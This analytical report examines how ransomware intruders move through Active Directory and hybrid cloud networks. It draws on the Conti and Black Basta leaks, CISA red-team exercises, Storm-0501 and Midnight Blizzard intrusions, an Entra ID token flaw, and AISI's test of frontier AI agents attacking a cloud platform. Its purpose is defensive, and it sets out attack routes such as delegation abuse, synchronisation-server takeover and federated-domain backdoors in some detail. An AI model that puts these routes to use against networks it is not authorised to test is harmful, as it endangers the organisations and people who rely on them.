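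Deleting backups takes away the victim's alternative to paying, though it doesn't help intruders spread. Windows keeps its restore copies on the same machine as the files, so an intruder with administrator rights can delete both. Figures from two security firms, Arete and Cyentia, summarized by Woods and Seymour, suggest that having backups may not be enough. Ransomware victims with backups were about as likely to pay as those without, but victims that were able to recover paid in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for the others.

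Working from a manual also makes intruders easier to recognise. The Conti manual recommended stopping antivirus software with a program that its makers had not updated for years. Talos pointed out that defenders can identify it by its digital fingerprint, which does not change.

Even so, defenders may have little time. Cyclonis' *Massive Black Basta Leak Exposes the Inner Workings of a Ransomware Giant*, which summarises other researchers' work, describes a 2023 attack on a Brazilian company that began with stolen credentials. Within two days, Black Basta had taken over the network, copied sensitive data and installed its ransomware, so defenders who left an alarm unread over a weekend would have been too late to stop the attack.

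### How common these conditions are

The available figures come from organisations that let a researcher, a government team or a security company examine their networks. Each of these groups of organisations differs from companies in general, and nobody has examined a random sample of company networks.

The most detailed data still come from Dunagan and colleagues, who mapped a single organisation in 2007. In one calculation, they assumed that every ticket disappeared immediately after its owner logged on, so an intruder could use only logons that happened after the break-in. They tested 100 random starting machines. From the median machine, an intruder could still reach more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days. Clearing old sessions would therefore have done little for this organisation, because an intruder could use new logons instead.

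A few careless decisions caused much of the exposure. Dunagan and colleagues attribute the sharp improvement after their first round of changes to just nine of them, which removed administrator rights from very large groups.

The 2009 study covered only one organisation because the data amounted to instructions for breaking into it, which few companies would share. The researchers expected many others to be just as exposed, since granting extra rights is often the easiest way to get a job done on Windows and companies had no tool that showed the combined effect of those rights. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but BloodHound, LAPS and Credential Guard all came later, so this organisation's results are a poor guide to a company today.

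For a wider view, NSA and CISA (2023) published a list of the ten most common misconfigurations in large organisations. Field Effect's *Top misconfigurations of 2022 revealed by the NSA and CISA* (2023) reproduces the list, which includes:

- default settings that nobody has changed
- poor separation of user and administrator privileges
- a lack of segmentation
- poor patch management
- weak or badly configured multi-factor authentication
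- poor credential hygiene, such as weak passwords
- too little monitoring of the internal network

These categories cover all of the five conditions in the table of Conti's methods except reachable backups. CISA (2023) described the weaknesses as systemic in many large organisations, including some with mature security.

According to NSA (2023), the list draws on the two agencies' security assessments and on the work of their threat-hunting and incident response teams. Neither agency sells assessments, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate. However, incident responders work on networks where something has already gone wrong, and many of the networks belonged to the US military or civilian government. The list also doesn't give the share of networks with each weakness. CISA also publishes yearly statistics from its assessments, but the organisations that request them may differ from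 those that don't.

Several findings from earlier sections bear on the same conditions, and each has its own bias:

| Source | Sample | Finding | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and Christensen, 2021 | Certificate services they checked | Nearly all were vulnerable | Their employer sells assessments |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Customers recovering from attacks | 98% had no tiers | Includes only victims |
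| Gordon, 2025 | Networks Gordon examined | In 91%, people other than domain administrators could create the accounts needed for BadSuccessor | A security company's research, not a random sample |
| Australian Signals Directorate, 2026 | Australian government bodies | 22% had reached the second maturity level in all eight strategies | Covers much more than administrator privileges |

Most of these biases probably make the average network look worse than it is. A company that has just suffered an attack is more likely to have had weak controls, and a firm that sells assessments benefits from alarming results. But customers who pay for an assessment may care more about security than most companies do, which would make the average network worse than the figures suggest. I would not use these figures to estimate a percentage for the average company.

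Recent vendor reports don't settle the matter. SpecterOps (2025) says that companies managing their attack paths almost always focus on access to their most privileged accounts, which may leave routes to ordinary servers open.

The overall finding is credible because sources with different interests agree. A criminal group trained novices to look for weak service accounts and unpatched servers, and government teams with nothing to sell found that weak credentials and slow patching were common.

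### Questionnaires and insurance claims

Even if the conditions are common, removing them may not prevent many attacks. The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by Marsh McLennan, the parent company of an insurance broker. It matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance records from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both paid claims and notices of incidents that caused no insured loss as events.

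For each question, Marsh McLennan calculated a figure it called signal strength:

signal strength = (share of companies answering "no" that had an event) ÷ (share of companies answering "yes" that had an event)

A figure of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an event. The hardening question had the highest figure, at 5.58, followed by central management of local administrator privileges (2.92), advanced endpoint security (2.23), and security monitoring (2.19).

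The label "hardening" is broader than the question behind it, which was whether the company's configuration tools, such as Group Policy, "enforce and redeploy configuration settings to systems". The question didn't cover what the settings were. The furniture maker could truthfully have answered "yes" while its tools gave every laptop the same local administrator password. The result is therefore evidence for keeping settings consistent, but it is little evidence about tiers, certificate templates or segmentation.

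The second result is more relevant to lateral movement, because an intruder usually needs administrator rights on a machine to steal other people's credentials from it. Only 35% of companies said they managed these rights centrally, and only 24% aimed to fix high-severity software flaws within a week. These answers are also useful for estimating how common weak controls are, although the companies were describing themselves and had an interest in looking insurable.

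### Do better-run companies explain the result?

Marsh McLennan tested each control separately. A company that enforces its settings probably also installs updates quickly, trains its staff and monitors its network, so the effect measured for any one control probably includes the effects of these other practices. Woods and Seymour point out that the study is open to this error because it didn't analyze several factors at once.

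One of its own results, a score of 0.85 for requiring multi-factor authentication for all administrator accounts, shows the problem. If the score reflected cause and effect, adding the requirement would make a company about 18% more likely to have an event, which is hard to believe. Marsh McLennan treats such a score as no discernible effect. Perhaps larger companies, or companies that criminals attack more often, are more likely to require multi-factor authentication. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple comparisons of security and harm can produce spurious results of this kind.

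A control can also look more effective than it is because well-managed companies are more likely to have it. Woods and Seymour cite Arete and Cyentia's finding that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore encrypted files, so the companies that had set it up were probably also better prepared to recover.

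Good management alone could produce a ratio as high as the 5.58 that Marsh McLennan found. Suppose that enforcing settings has no effect, and that 12% of badly run companies have an event in a year but only 1% of well-run ones do. If 90% of the companies that answer "no" are badly run, about 10.9% of the "no" group will have an event. If only 8% of the companies that answer "yes" are badly run, about 1.9% of the "yes" group will. The ratio is then about 5.8.

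That explanation requires badly run companies to be far more likely than well-run ones to have an event. If they were only three times as likely, the ratio could never exceed 3, however the two kinds of company were distributed between the answers. Another study that Woods and Seymour review suggests that ordinary differences are smaller, since 42% of organisations with six basic controls reported an attack, against 80% of those without them, a ratio of about 1.9.

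The 4% of sampled companies that answered "no" to the hardening question may have been unusual, though. Group Policy comes with Active Directory, so a company that doesn't use it or anything like it may barely have an IT department.

Such a small group also makes the ratio unstable. In a sample of 1,000 companies, 40 would have answered "no" and 960 "yes". If 19 of the 960 had an event, the ratio would be about 2.5 with two events among the 40, 5 with four, and 7.6 with six. Marsh McLennan also compared many questions and highlighted the highest scores, and chance is most likely to produce an extreme score when one group is very small. The 2.92 figure for local administrator privileges is lower but comes from a much more even split.

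Marsh's later study, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), reports a smaller effect. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with EDR was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. If these reductions compound, the chance is about 34% lower with full coverage than with none. The 2023 ratio for advanced endpoint security implied a reduction of about 55%, though the two studies addressed different questions.

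The same announcement still placed network hardening ahead of the other controls. But the next day, *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (Musselwhite, 2025) reported a version of the ranking in which incident response planning had moved from fifth place to fourth and hardening was no longer ahead of it. It is therefore unclear where Marsh now ranks hardening.

Better management and chance therefore probably account for a good part of the 5.58. Hardening probably still has some real effect, because other studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed also link a smaller attack surface to fewer incidents, and there is a clear technical reason for this. But the figure doesn't justify telling a company that hardening will make it five times safer. The insurance records also cover all kinds of events, so they can't be used to measure how often a control stopped an intruder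 who was already inside.

### Attackers who can create new routes

The leaks are good evidence that human intruders have relied on a short list of avoidable weaknesses. An inexperienced Conti trainee using the manual would have struggled at a company that had removed all five conditions. A more skilled colleague might have found another way in or picked an easier victim. The manual describes methods but not their results against well-defended companies, so we can't tell from it how often either happened.

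Conti had a financial reason to prefer easy victims. Gray and colleagues identified about $31.2 million in expenses, at least $21.9 million of it salaries for programmers and managers as well as the people who attacked networks. Extra weeks on a difficult network would have added to the cost of skilled labour. If an AI agent does the same work for a few dollars an hour, a control that protected a company by making it unprofitable to attack loses some of its value.

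The manual also relies mostly on other people's discoveries. It lists Telegram channels its authors found interesting, and Talos thinks they may have used some of these to follow new exploits. Software companies can often fix a flaw before a group like Conti learns to use it, and organizations that install the fix in time are safe from that flaw. An agent that finds flaws and writes exploits itself doesn't have to wait for anyone to publish them, so prompt patching can't protect against a flaw it finds until somebody else discovers it too.

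Tiered accounts and segmentation would still limit such an agent, because they work whether or not anyone knows about the flaw it uses. The leaks can't show how many new routes an agent would find in a network with these protections, or how quickly, because Conti and Black Basta so often found the old routes open.

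## US government red teams inside defended networks

The leaked manuals lack evidence about attacks on well-defended networks, and CISA's red teams provide some of it. The teams break into the networks of American government bodies and critical infrastructure operators, and CISA publishes accounts of some of the exercises. A team usually starts by trying to reach the organisation's most sensitive systems unnoticed, then deliberately acts conspicuously to see whether the defenders react.

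### A large organisation that tested itself regularly

CISA (2023) describes a three-month exercise in 2022 at a large infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. The organisation requested the test, and it already ran its own penetration tests and fixed what they found. The red team searched more than three million of the organisation's internet addresses without finding an easy way in, so it turned to phishing, and two of the seven employees it targeted ran the team's file.

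From a compromised workstation, the team read the directory and learned that several ordinary employees had administrator rights on a document server. It phished those employees too and gained access through one of them. The document server was one of 52 machines with unconstrained delegation, so it held other users' ticket-granting tickets. The team made a domain controller connect to the server, captured the controller's ticket and took over the domain. It also copied the key that protects the domain's ticket-granting tickets, which let it forge a ticket for any user. Nobody had changed the password behind that key for more than ten years.

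The organisation had firewalls between its sites and between subnets within them, but the firewalls had to let some systems through. A server that distributed software could reach similar servers at every other site, and the team used it to spread. At one site, only domain controllers could cross from the public part of the network to the private part. The team already controlled these, so it used them to cross.

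The team reached neither of the two sensitive systems that the organisation had named as targets. It had probable passwords for one, but a prompt for a second factor stopped it. It had a plan for the other that CISA considered viable, but it ran out of time.

The defenders noticed none of this. The red team then staged 13 events to provoke them, and three drew a reaction. Someone isolated a machine that was copying the directory, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. Nobody reacted when the team created new domain administrator accounts.

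### A federal agency without advance notice

In July 2024, CISA published an account of an exercise from the SILENTSHIELD programme at a large federal agency. The exercise lasted about eight months in 2023, and the agency's defenders didn't know about it for the first five.

The team first got in through a web server with a known, unpatched flaw. The server was one of a group of machines running Solaris, a version of Unix. Most of them had the same local accounts, so one weak password let the team into many of them. The password failed on servers where administrators had changed it, so the team looked for another account and found one belonging to a security scanner, which logged on to every server to check for flaws. The team captured the scanner's password and took over the rest of the Solaris machines. The team still couldn't enter the Windows network because it had no Windows credentials.

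The red team got into the Windows network by phishing an employee. It then found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. The passwords for two powerful accounts on the list had not changed in more than eight years, and one of those accounts could administer most of the servers in the domain.

The agency had an identity management tool that blocked pass-the-hash and pass-the-ticket attacks. But the two old accounts weren't enrolled in it, so the team could log on with their passwords. The team could also take over the sessions of people already logged on. The agency gave some types of administrator their own jump servers, but server administrators and domain administrators occasionally shared one. The team waited on a shared jump server until a domain administrator logged on, then used that session to reach a domain controller.

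Strict tiering forbids this kind of sharing, but it might not have protected the agency, because the other old account was already a domain administrator in the parent domain.

The agency's directory also had trust relationships with other federal organisations. In one partner's domain, the team used Kerberoasting to guess a service account's password, but the account had too few rights to help them move further. A second partner had a service account with a weak password and high privileges, which the team used to get onto one of that partner's machines.

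The defenders had several chances to notice the red team. EDR software quarantined some of the team's tools, but staff did not always review its alerts daily. One of the team's programs malfunctioned and sent 8 GB of traffic in an afternoon without raising an alarm. The Solaris administrators became suspicious and investigated for weeks, but the security staff never heard about it. The red team could see the investigation, so it reinstalled its software under another name and carried on.

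### An operator whose defenders fought back

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a red-team exercise of about three months at another infrastructure operator. Phishing failed this time. One employee ran the team's files, but a security product the team didn't know about blocked them. The team then found a hidden program on a web server that let it run commands on the server. The program was probably left over from an earlier security test.

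The web server could reach a file share with the home folders of hundreds of Linux users. The organisation had turned off one of the share's default protections to keep a few old systems working, so an intruder with full control of the web server could read every folder. The team found 61 private keys, which Linux administrators use in place of passwords, including keys for two highly privileged accounts with full control of hundreds of servers. The share also held an unprotected certificate for a Windows server, one of 42 machines with unconstrained delegation. The team used the certificate to take over that server and then a domain controller, about two weeks after getting in.

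The defenders did much better here than in the two earlier exercises. They declared an incident and spent several weeks removing the team's access to all but four machines. They found one of the intrusions because the team used a powerful key at odd times and for unusually long sessions. CISA reports that the team had to spend significant time rebuilding its position, and that the defenders delayed its access to many sensitive systems.

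The defenders, however, began to search only after CISA had officially warned the organisation about the hidden program, and a real intruder would not have sent a warning. Most of what they found was on Linux machines, and they missed the takeover of the Windows domain. To remove the team completely, they would have had to shut down a server that hundreds of systems depended on. We also don't know whether they would have won, because the organisation eventually agreed to let them stand down so that the team could continue.

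The team got into an operator's control screen and a database that receives data from the devices that control physical equipment, but it never reached the network with those devices. It also took over workstations that administrators used on several isolated networks, and waited for somebody to connect one to such a network. After several weeks it lost access to the workstations, having received no communication from any of the isolated networks.

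### Nearly identical attacks on two organisations

In August 2026 CISA reported on two exercises it had run at the same time, one at a government services body and one at a water utility. The team used nearly identical methods in both, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a bulletin from the water sector's security association. The team took over the Windows domain in both places.

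At the government body, the team started with a web application that still had its default passwords (IntelFusions, *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did*, 2026). It used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address, which got it onto four workstations. A certificate template then let it request certificates in the names of privileged accounts, the first of the flaws Schroeder and Christensen had described five years earlier. Nobody responded to the alerts, which were buried under thousands of false ones. The team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

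The water utility's staff caught the team's first malicious file and took three machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. That ended the intrusion, so CISA continued from an "assumed breach", in which the team starts with access to the network. The defenders caught some of the team's later activity, according to GRC Report, but the team still reached the domain controllers and the utility's sensitive systems.

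The utility's fast response would have stopped a real intruder on this attempt, but it didn't make the network much harder to cross. An intruder who returned with a file that the staff missed might have gone as far as the red team did.

### A search that found no intruder

An infrastructure organisation invited CISA and the US Coast Guard (USCG) to carry out a threat hunt, which is a search for signs that an intruder is already in the network. They found no intruder, but they did find some of the same weaknesses that the red teams had used (CISA and USCG, 2025).

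A few local administrator accounts had identical passwords on many workstations, and the passwords never expired. Anyone on a workstation that held the setup scripts could read the passwords in plain text. With permission, the analysts used one of these passwords to log on to a workstation and connect from it to another. The usual remedy is Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS). The problem affected only workstations, so it would not by itself have given an intruder access to the servers.

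An ordinary employee's account on an office workstation could also connect to the network that controlled industrial equipment. The organisation had chosen certain machines as gateways to that network but hadn't given them the extra security and monitoring they needed.

Not finding an intruder is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. Workstations didn't send their logs to the central system, and the organisation didn't keep logs long enough for a thorough search of past activity. CISA and USCG could not check for misuse of the shared administrator accounts, although these were the easiest way to move around the network.

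### The networks compared

The table leaves out the water utility, where the team needed an assumed breach to continue.

| Organisation and year of report | Controls present | Controls missing | Route that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure organisation, 2023 | Strong service account passwords, firewalls between sites, a second factor on one sensitive system | Limits on delegation, separate administrator accounts, effective monitoring | From an employee with too many rights to a document server, then a domain controller |
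| Federal agency, 2024 | A tool that blocked stolen hashes and tickets, separate jump servers for some roles | Full enrolment in the tool, segmentation, regular review of alerts | From an old password file to a shared jump server, then a domain controller |
| Infrastructure operator, 2024 | Strong service account passwords, separate administrator accounts, active defenders on Linux | Protection for stored keys, limits on delegation, a firewall between public and internal servers | From a web server to a file share full of keys, then a domain controller |
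| Infrastructure organisation (threat hunt), 2025 | Designated gateways to industrial equipment | Unique local passwords, hardened gateways, adequate logs | From one workstation to others, and from the office network to industrial equipment |
| Government services body, 2026 | Endpoint security software | Changed default passwords, safe certificate templates, response to alerts | From a web application to four workstations, then a certificate in an administrator's name |

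### Did the team always find a path?

The red team took over the Windows domain in all five exercises, which CISA says is not unusual in its engagements. This supports the view that skilled humans usually find some path through a defended network.

These results don't show that every network has such a path. Where CISA describes the route to the domain controller, the team exploited weaknesses with known fixes, such as unconstrained delegation, old passwords and a bad certificate template. None of these steps required an undiscovered software flaw. If the organisations had fully applied the controls in the earlier sections, the routes in the table would not have existed. The team might have found others, but the exercises didn't test that, because none of the networks was hardened so thoroughly.

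The exercises do show how hard it is to harden a network completely. The organisation in the 2022 exercise invested in hardening after each of its own tests and still had 52 machines with unconstrained delegation, of which the red team needed only one. The federal agency had bought a tool that stopped pass-the-hash, but the team got around it with two accounts the agency had not enrolled.

Even with control of the domain, the team couldn't reach the two sensitive systems in the 2022 exercise or the industrial devices in the 2024 one. These targets had additional protection, such as a separate network or a second authentication factor, that domain control alone didn't bypass.

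### How well the individual controls held

Strong passwords on service accounts were the clearest success. The team tried to crack the hashes of 610 service accounts in the 2022 exercise and 115 in the one published in November 2024, and it didn't crack any. In the federal exercise, it cracked service account passwords at both partner organisations. The teams had similar skills, so password strength most likely explains the difference. However, at the two organisations with strong passwords, the team still reached the domain controllers by another route, through delegation.

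The federal agency's identity management tool similarly hampered the team's movements, and the team had to look for accounts and sessions that the tool didn't cover. Changed passwords on some of the Solaris servers also forced the team to switch to the scanner's account.

Other controls stopped the teams but might have failed against more time or preparation. The second factor stopped the team in 2022, but the exercise ended before the team could try a workaround. The team on the federal agency's Solaris servers couldn't get into its Windows network, but several Windows service accounts had weak passwords, and CISA thinks an intruder could probably have got in with prolonged guessing. The product that blocked the phishing files in the other 2024 exercise had an advantage because the team hadn't tested the files against it.

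These time-limited results are the least reassuring for a company facing persistent AI agents. The weaknesses are also relevant to agents. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that attackers using AI frameworks target the same vulnerabilities with the same techniques, only faster and on a larger scale.

### A small and selected sample

Even if CISA had picked the five networks at random, five takeovers would not rule out that a large minority of comparable networks could resist takeover. If the red team could take over only 55% of comparable networks, the chance of it taking over all five would be 0.55^5, or about 5%.

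The sample isn't random, either. Four of the five organisations asked for the test, perhaps because they cared more about security than most or already suspected problems. The exception was the federal agency, which CISA can legally test without permission. The agency did no better than the volunteers, but it is only one case.

CISA also chooses which exercises to write up, with the aim of teaching other organisations. An exercise in which the team got stuck on the first laptop would offer fewer lessons about what to fix, so CISA may be less likely to publish it. CISA says its teams often gain access to the directory, which suggests that the published cases are not unusual in that respect. But it doesn't say in how many exercises the team failed, which is needed to estimate how often hardening stops a skilled intruder.

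Some of the networks also ran old versions of Windows. The document server in the 2022 exercise ran Windows Server 2012 R2, which predates Credential Guard, and the operator in the November 2024 report had machines running the same version. The team might have had more trouble on a network with current versions of Windows and their newer defaults.

The rules of the exercises gave the team some advantages over a real intruder and some disadvantages. In the November 2024 case, the organisation told the team which address ranges held its sensitive systems and later called off its defenders. But the team had only about three months, and it had to report the flaw it had come in through, so it lost much of its access.

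## Moving between on-premises networks and cloud accounts

CISA's red teams aimed first for the domain controllers, but many companies now keep much of what an intruder wants in cloud services. The furniture maker might have its email in Microsoft 365 and its backups in Azure, Microsoft's service for renting servers and storage. The accounts for both are in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory. Each customer has a separate part of Entra ID, called a tenant, and the most powerful role in a tenant is Global Administrator.

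Companies usually link this directory to their Active Directory so that employees can use one account and one password for everything. This arrangement is called hybrid identity. An intruder who controls one directory can often use the links to get into the other.

### The links between the two directories

The most common link is synchronisation. Microsoft (2024) describes Entra Connect, a program that runs on one of the company's own servers and copies accounts and password data to the cloud every few minutes. It uses at least two service accounts. The one in Active Directory can copy the directory's contents and change passwords, and the one in Entra ID updates the cloud accounts. The server stores both accounts' passwords encrypted, but the program must decrypt them to work, so an intruder with full control of the server can usually decrypt them too.

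Some companies use federation, in which Entra ID relies on another system to check who is signing in. That system signs a statement of the employee's identity, and Entra ID accepts it if the signature matches a certificate it has on record. An intruder who steals the signing key can sign in as any employee in the federated domain, even if the employees change their passwords. A Global Administrator can do the same without stealing a key, because the role allows them to register a new certificate.

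Applications have their own cloud identities. For example, a program that archives email signs in with a secret or a certificate, and an administrator may have given it permission to read every mailbox. Like a scheduled task, it can't respond to a prompt for a second factor.

Device-management tools let cloud administrators control on-premises machines. Mandiant's red team used one to run its own program on a client's dedicated workstations. If a company manages its domain administrators' workstations from the cloud, an intruder with the right cloud role can wait on one of them for a domain administrator to log on. Random local passwords, strong service account passwords and internal firewalls don't block this route, because the tool already has permission to run programs on those workstations.

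### Storm-0501's attacks in 2024

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that has attacked American school districts, hospitals and government bodies. In the attacks Microsoft described in 2024, the group often got in through known flaws in unpatched servers. It collected credentials from one machine, used them to reach others, and repeated this until it had a domain administrator's account. Controls against lateral movement apply to this stage, and a company with strict tiers might have stopped the group there.

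The group then had two ways into the cloud. It looked for the Entra Connect servers and extracted the passwords of the synchronisation accounts, which can let an intruder reset synchronised employees' cloud passwords. In some cases, a domain administrator whose account the group had stolen also had a Global Administrator account with multi-factor authentication turned off. If the administrator used the same password for both accounts, or had saved the cloud password in a browser on a compromised machine, the group could sign in.

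Once it had Global Administrator privileges, the group registered a federated domain that it controlled. This let it sign in as any user in the tenant without a second factor. A victim that rebuilt its Active Directory from scratch would still have had the backdoor in its cloud directory. The group then encrypted some victims' machines with ransomware, but in other cases it only kept the backdoor.

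Credential Guard and random local passwords were irrelevant to the group's move into the cloud, because the group already controlled the domain. Multi-factor authentication on the Global Administrator accounts would have mattered most. It would not have protected every ordinary employee's email, though, because an intruder on an employee's laptop may be able to steal a cloud session the employee has already approved with a second factor.

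### The 2025 attack

A year later, Microsoft (2025) described an attack by the same group on a large company with several subsidiaries. Each subsidiary had its own Active Directory domain, the domains trusted one another, and the company had several cloud tenants. Only one of the compromised domains had much EDR coverage, and the intruders checked whether EDR was running on a machine before they acted on it.

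They were already domain administrators when they turned to the cloud. They took over a synchronisation server and used its cloud account to map the first tenant. They then tried to sign in as several privileged users, but every attempt failed. The tenant required a second factor and used Conditional Access, an Entra ID feature that checks conditions such as device and location at each sign-in.

The intruders moved through the company's domains to a second synchronisation server, which served a different tenant. There they found a Global Administrator account that no person used and that had no second factor registered. The account was a copy of one in Active Directory. The intruders reset the password in Active Directory, and the synchronisation service copied the new password to the cloud. When they signed in, Entra ID prompted them to register a second factor, and they registered their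 own.

They still had to get past a rule that let administrators into Azure only from machines registered in both directories. Their attempts from several of the company's machines failed before they found a server that qualified.

The intruders replaced the account's password, so a 120-character one would not have stopped them, and they didn't need to steal its hash from memory. An account that existed only in Entra ID would have blocked this route, because a domain administrator can't change such an account's password. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that the synchronisation service was unavailable for administrators' cloud accounts, which seems inconsistent with this attack. Companies shouldn't rely on that exception to protect an administrator whose account is in both directories.

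The intruders had valid credentials for the first tenant and still couldn't sign in, which is some evidence that the cloud controls work. That didn't protect the company, because the intruders could also reach a weaker tenant. The rule about registered machines slowed them down but didn't stop them. An AI agent could easily try every machine in the company, although each failed sign-in would give the defenders another chance to notice. If the rule had accepted only the administrators' dedicated workstations, the intruders would have had far fewer usable machines to find.

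With full control of the tenant, the intruders made themselves owners of all the Azure subscriptions they could reach, copied the company's data and started deleting it and the backups. Locks and policies against deletion stopped them at first, but the intruders removed many of these protections. Some storage stayed protected, so they encrypted it with their own key and deleted the key. This was not enough to hold the data to ransom, because Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default. Microsoft recommends purge protection, which stops anyone from permanently destroying a key before that period ends.

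### Midnight Blizzard's breach of Microsoft

Unlike Storm-0501, Midnight Blizzard didn't have to take over an on-premises network first. The American and British governments identify this group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January 2024 that the group had been reading the email of some Microsoft employees, including senior leaders and security and legal staff. The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on January 12, at least six weeks later. At first, the intruders looked for what Microsoft knew about them.

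The group got in by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Microsoft (2024) explained that the intruders kept to a limited number of accounts and made few attempts, so they didn't trigger the usual lockouts. They also sent their traffic through home internet connections, which made it impractical to block them by IP address. They guessed the password of an account without multi-factor authentication in an old test tenant.

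The intruders used a test account, which should have given them little access, to reach an old test application with high privileges in Microsoft's corporate environment. They then created new applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to employees' mailboxes.

Microsoft could have applied every on-premises control perfectly and still lost the same email, because the route it described did not require the intruders to steal a hash from a laptop, cross an internal firewall or reach a domain controller. Multi-factor authentication on the test account would probably have kept the group out, and Microsoft says its current policies would require it on any new tenant of this kind. Removing the old application's privileges would have been a more complete remedy, because it would have protected the mailboxes from anyone who got into the test tenant, however they got in. Under a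 tiered model, an application that can open executives' mailboxes needs the protection of a top-tier system, even if its owners call it a test.

### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

Both groups exploited decisions that the victims could have changed. In September 2025 the Dutch security researcher Mollema published details of a flaw that no customer could have done anything about. *One Token to rule them all* describes how Microsoft's own services used undocumented tokens to act on behalf of users when communicating with one another. An old interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from, so someone with a token from their own tenant could act as a Global Administrator in almost any other company's. Mollema tested this only on tenants they had permission to use, and says it did not apply to the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

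The tokens were not subject to Conditional Access, and Mollema concluded that no setting would have protected a carefully hardened tenant. Cloud-only administrator accounts would not have helped either, because the attacker could impersonate those too. Reading the directory left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes usually appeared there, but they looked much like a real administrator's work. MITRE (2025), which maintains the public catalogue of software flaws, lists the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10.

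Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. Microsoft told The Stack that it had found no evidence of abuse. Customers can't check this because the tokens left so few records. SecurityWeek pointed out that Microsoft, in its official notice, said only that customers didn't need to act, which gave little idea of how serious the flaw had been.

The speed of the fix is an advantage of cloud services. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every company has to install the update, and some take months. Here one repair protected everyone in three days. But an attacker who had found the flaw first could have used it against nearly every customer, however well each had hardened its own tenant. Customers could still have limited the damage by keeping some backups where no Entra ID account could delete them.

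### Controls at the boundary

Microsoft recommends that Global Administrators and other privileged users have cloud accounts with no tie to Active Directory. This helps prevent an intruder on the on-premises network from taking over those accounts by resetting a password. If the company also keeps its domain administrators' accounts out of the cloud, the separation helps protect the on-premises network from an intruder in the cloud. Administrators then have another account to manage, and the company needs to register a second factor for each account before granting it any privileges. Otherwise an intruder may register one first, as Storm-0501 did.

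The synchronisation server belongs in Tier 0. Microsoft in effect recommends this by advising that only domain administrators or a similarly restricted group manage it. Companies can easily overlook the server because it looks like routine infrastructure, but an intruder who takes it over can gain control of the domain and a way into the cloud. Moving it into Tier 0 protects against intruders who have only reached ordinary servers. It wouldn't have kept out the intruders in the 2025 case, who were already domain administrators.

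The synchronisation account always does the same few things from the same place, so a company can restrict it to known network addresses and set an alarm for any unusual activity. An intruder working from the server itself would still pass the address check. Microsoft has also reduced the permissions of the account's role in Entra ID, and recommends using a security chip to make the server's stored secrets harder to extract.

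Conditional Access needs to cover every employee, because a domain administrator can reset any synchronised employee's password and wait for the change to sync to the cloud. For federated domains, a company can set Entra ID to perform its own multifactor authentication and ignore the federated identity provider's claim to have done so. This makes a stolen signing key less useful. Defenders should also investigate any new federated domain immediately, since companies rarely have reason to add one.

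Reviewing application permissions takes the most work of these controls, because someone has to find out what each application does and whether anybody still uses it. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lets administrators restrict an application to named mailboxes, so the furniture maker's invoicing program could read only the accounts department's mail. Tight permissions do hinder intruders. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion in which a group called Storm-2949 tried to add its own credentials to an application, so that it could return later without the stolen user accounts. The attempt failed because the group lacked the necessary permissions. The group then kept looking for other applications and took over three more employees' accounts by deceiving people.

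### AI agents in cloud accounts

Attackers have begun to use AI agents to exploit application identities. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used an agent framework called ARTEX to search GitHub, a code-sharing site, for application secrets published there. Agents then used the secrets to act inside the victims' tenants. In *Storm-3168*, Weizman and Mudi (2026) describe what they call agent-driven attacks on Azure through compromised application identities. In one 18-hour intrusion, the attackers deleted most of the storage accounts they had targeted, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026).

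Finding an exposed secret takes little skill, so a better test of what agents add is whether they can find a route that skilled engineers have missed. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reports testing this for two weeks on a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defences as the original but held no real data. AISI assumed that an attacker had a researcher's ordinary access to one virtual machine and wanted to reach other researchers' data.

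The staff used frontier models in three ways. They had a coding agent review the platform's source code, they let an agent attack the staging copy on its own, and a security researcher attacked it with a model's help, approving each action. The code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of these were harmless, unexploitable or deliberate choices, and only experienced engineers could sort them, so this method took the most human time.

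Both kinds of live attack revealed a five-step route that let an ordinary user impersonate others and reach their work without the victims clicking on anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and running the models for the whole exercise cost less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

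AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, such as repeated attempts to take on other identities. Nobody was trying to remove the agent, so the exercise can't show whether it would have finished before a security team stopped it. The agent also started inside the platform, and staff who knew the platform had set up the test. An outside attacker would have to break in first and spend effort on attempts that lead nowhere. The platform wasn't built on Entra ID, and AISI's hardened test network has no cloud services, so neither result measures how well an agent could move between Active Directory and a Microsoft tenant.

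Even so, £150 is cheap enough for attackers to search many companies' cloud accounts for complicated mistakes. Defenders can afford it too, and they have the advantage of searching first, with the source code and full permissions, and repeating the search after every change. They benefit only if someone has time to check the results and fix the mistakes. The furniture maker could afford the model, but it may not employ anyone who can tell which of the model's findings are real.

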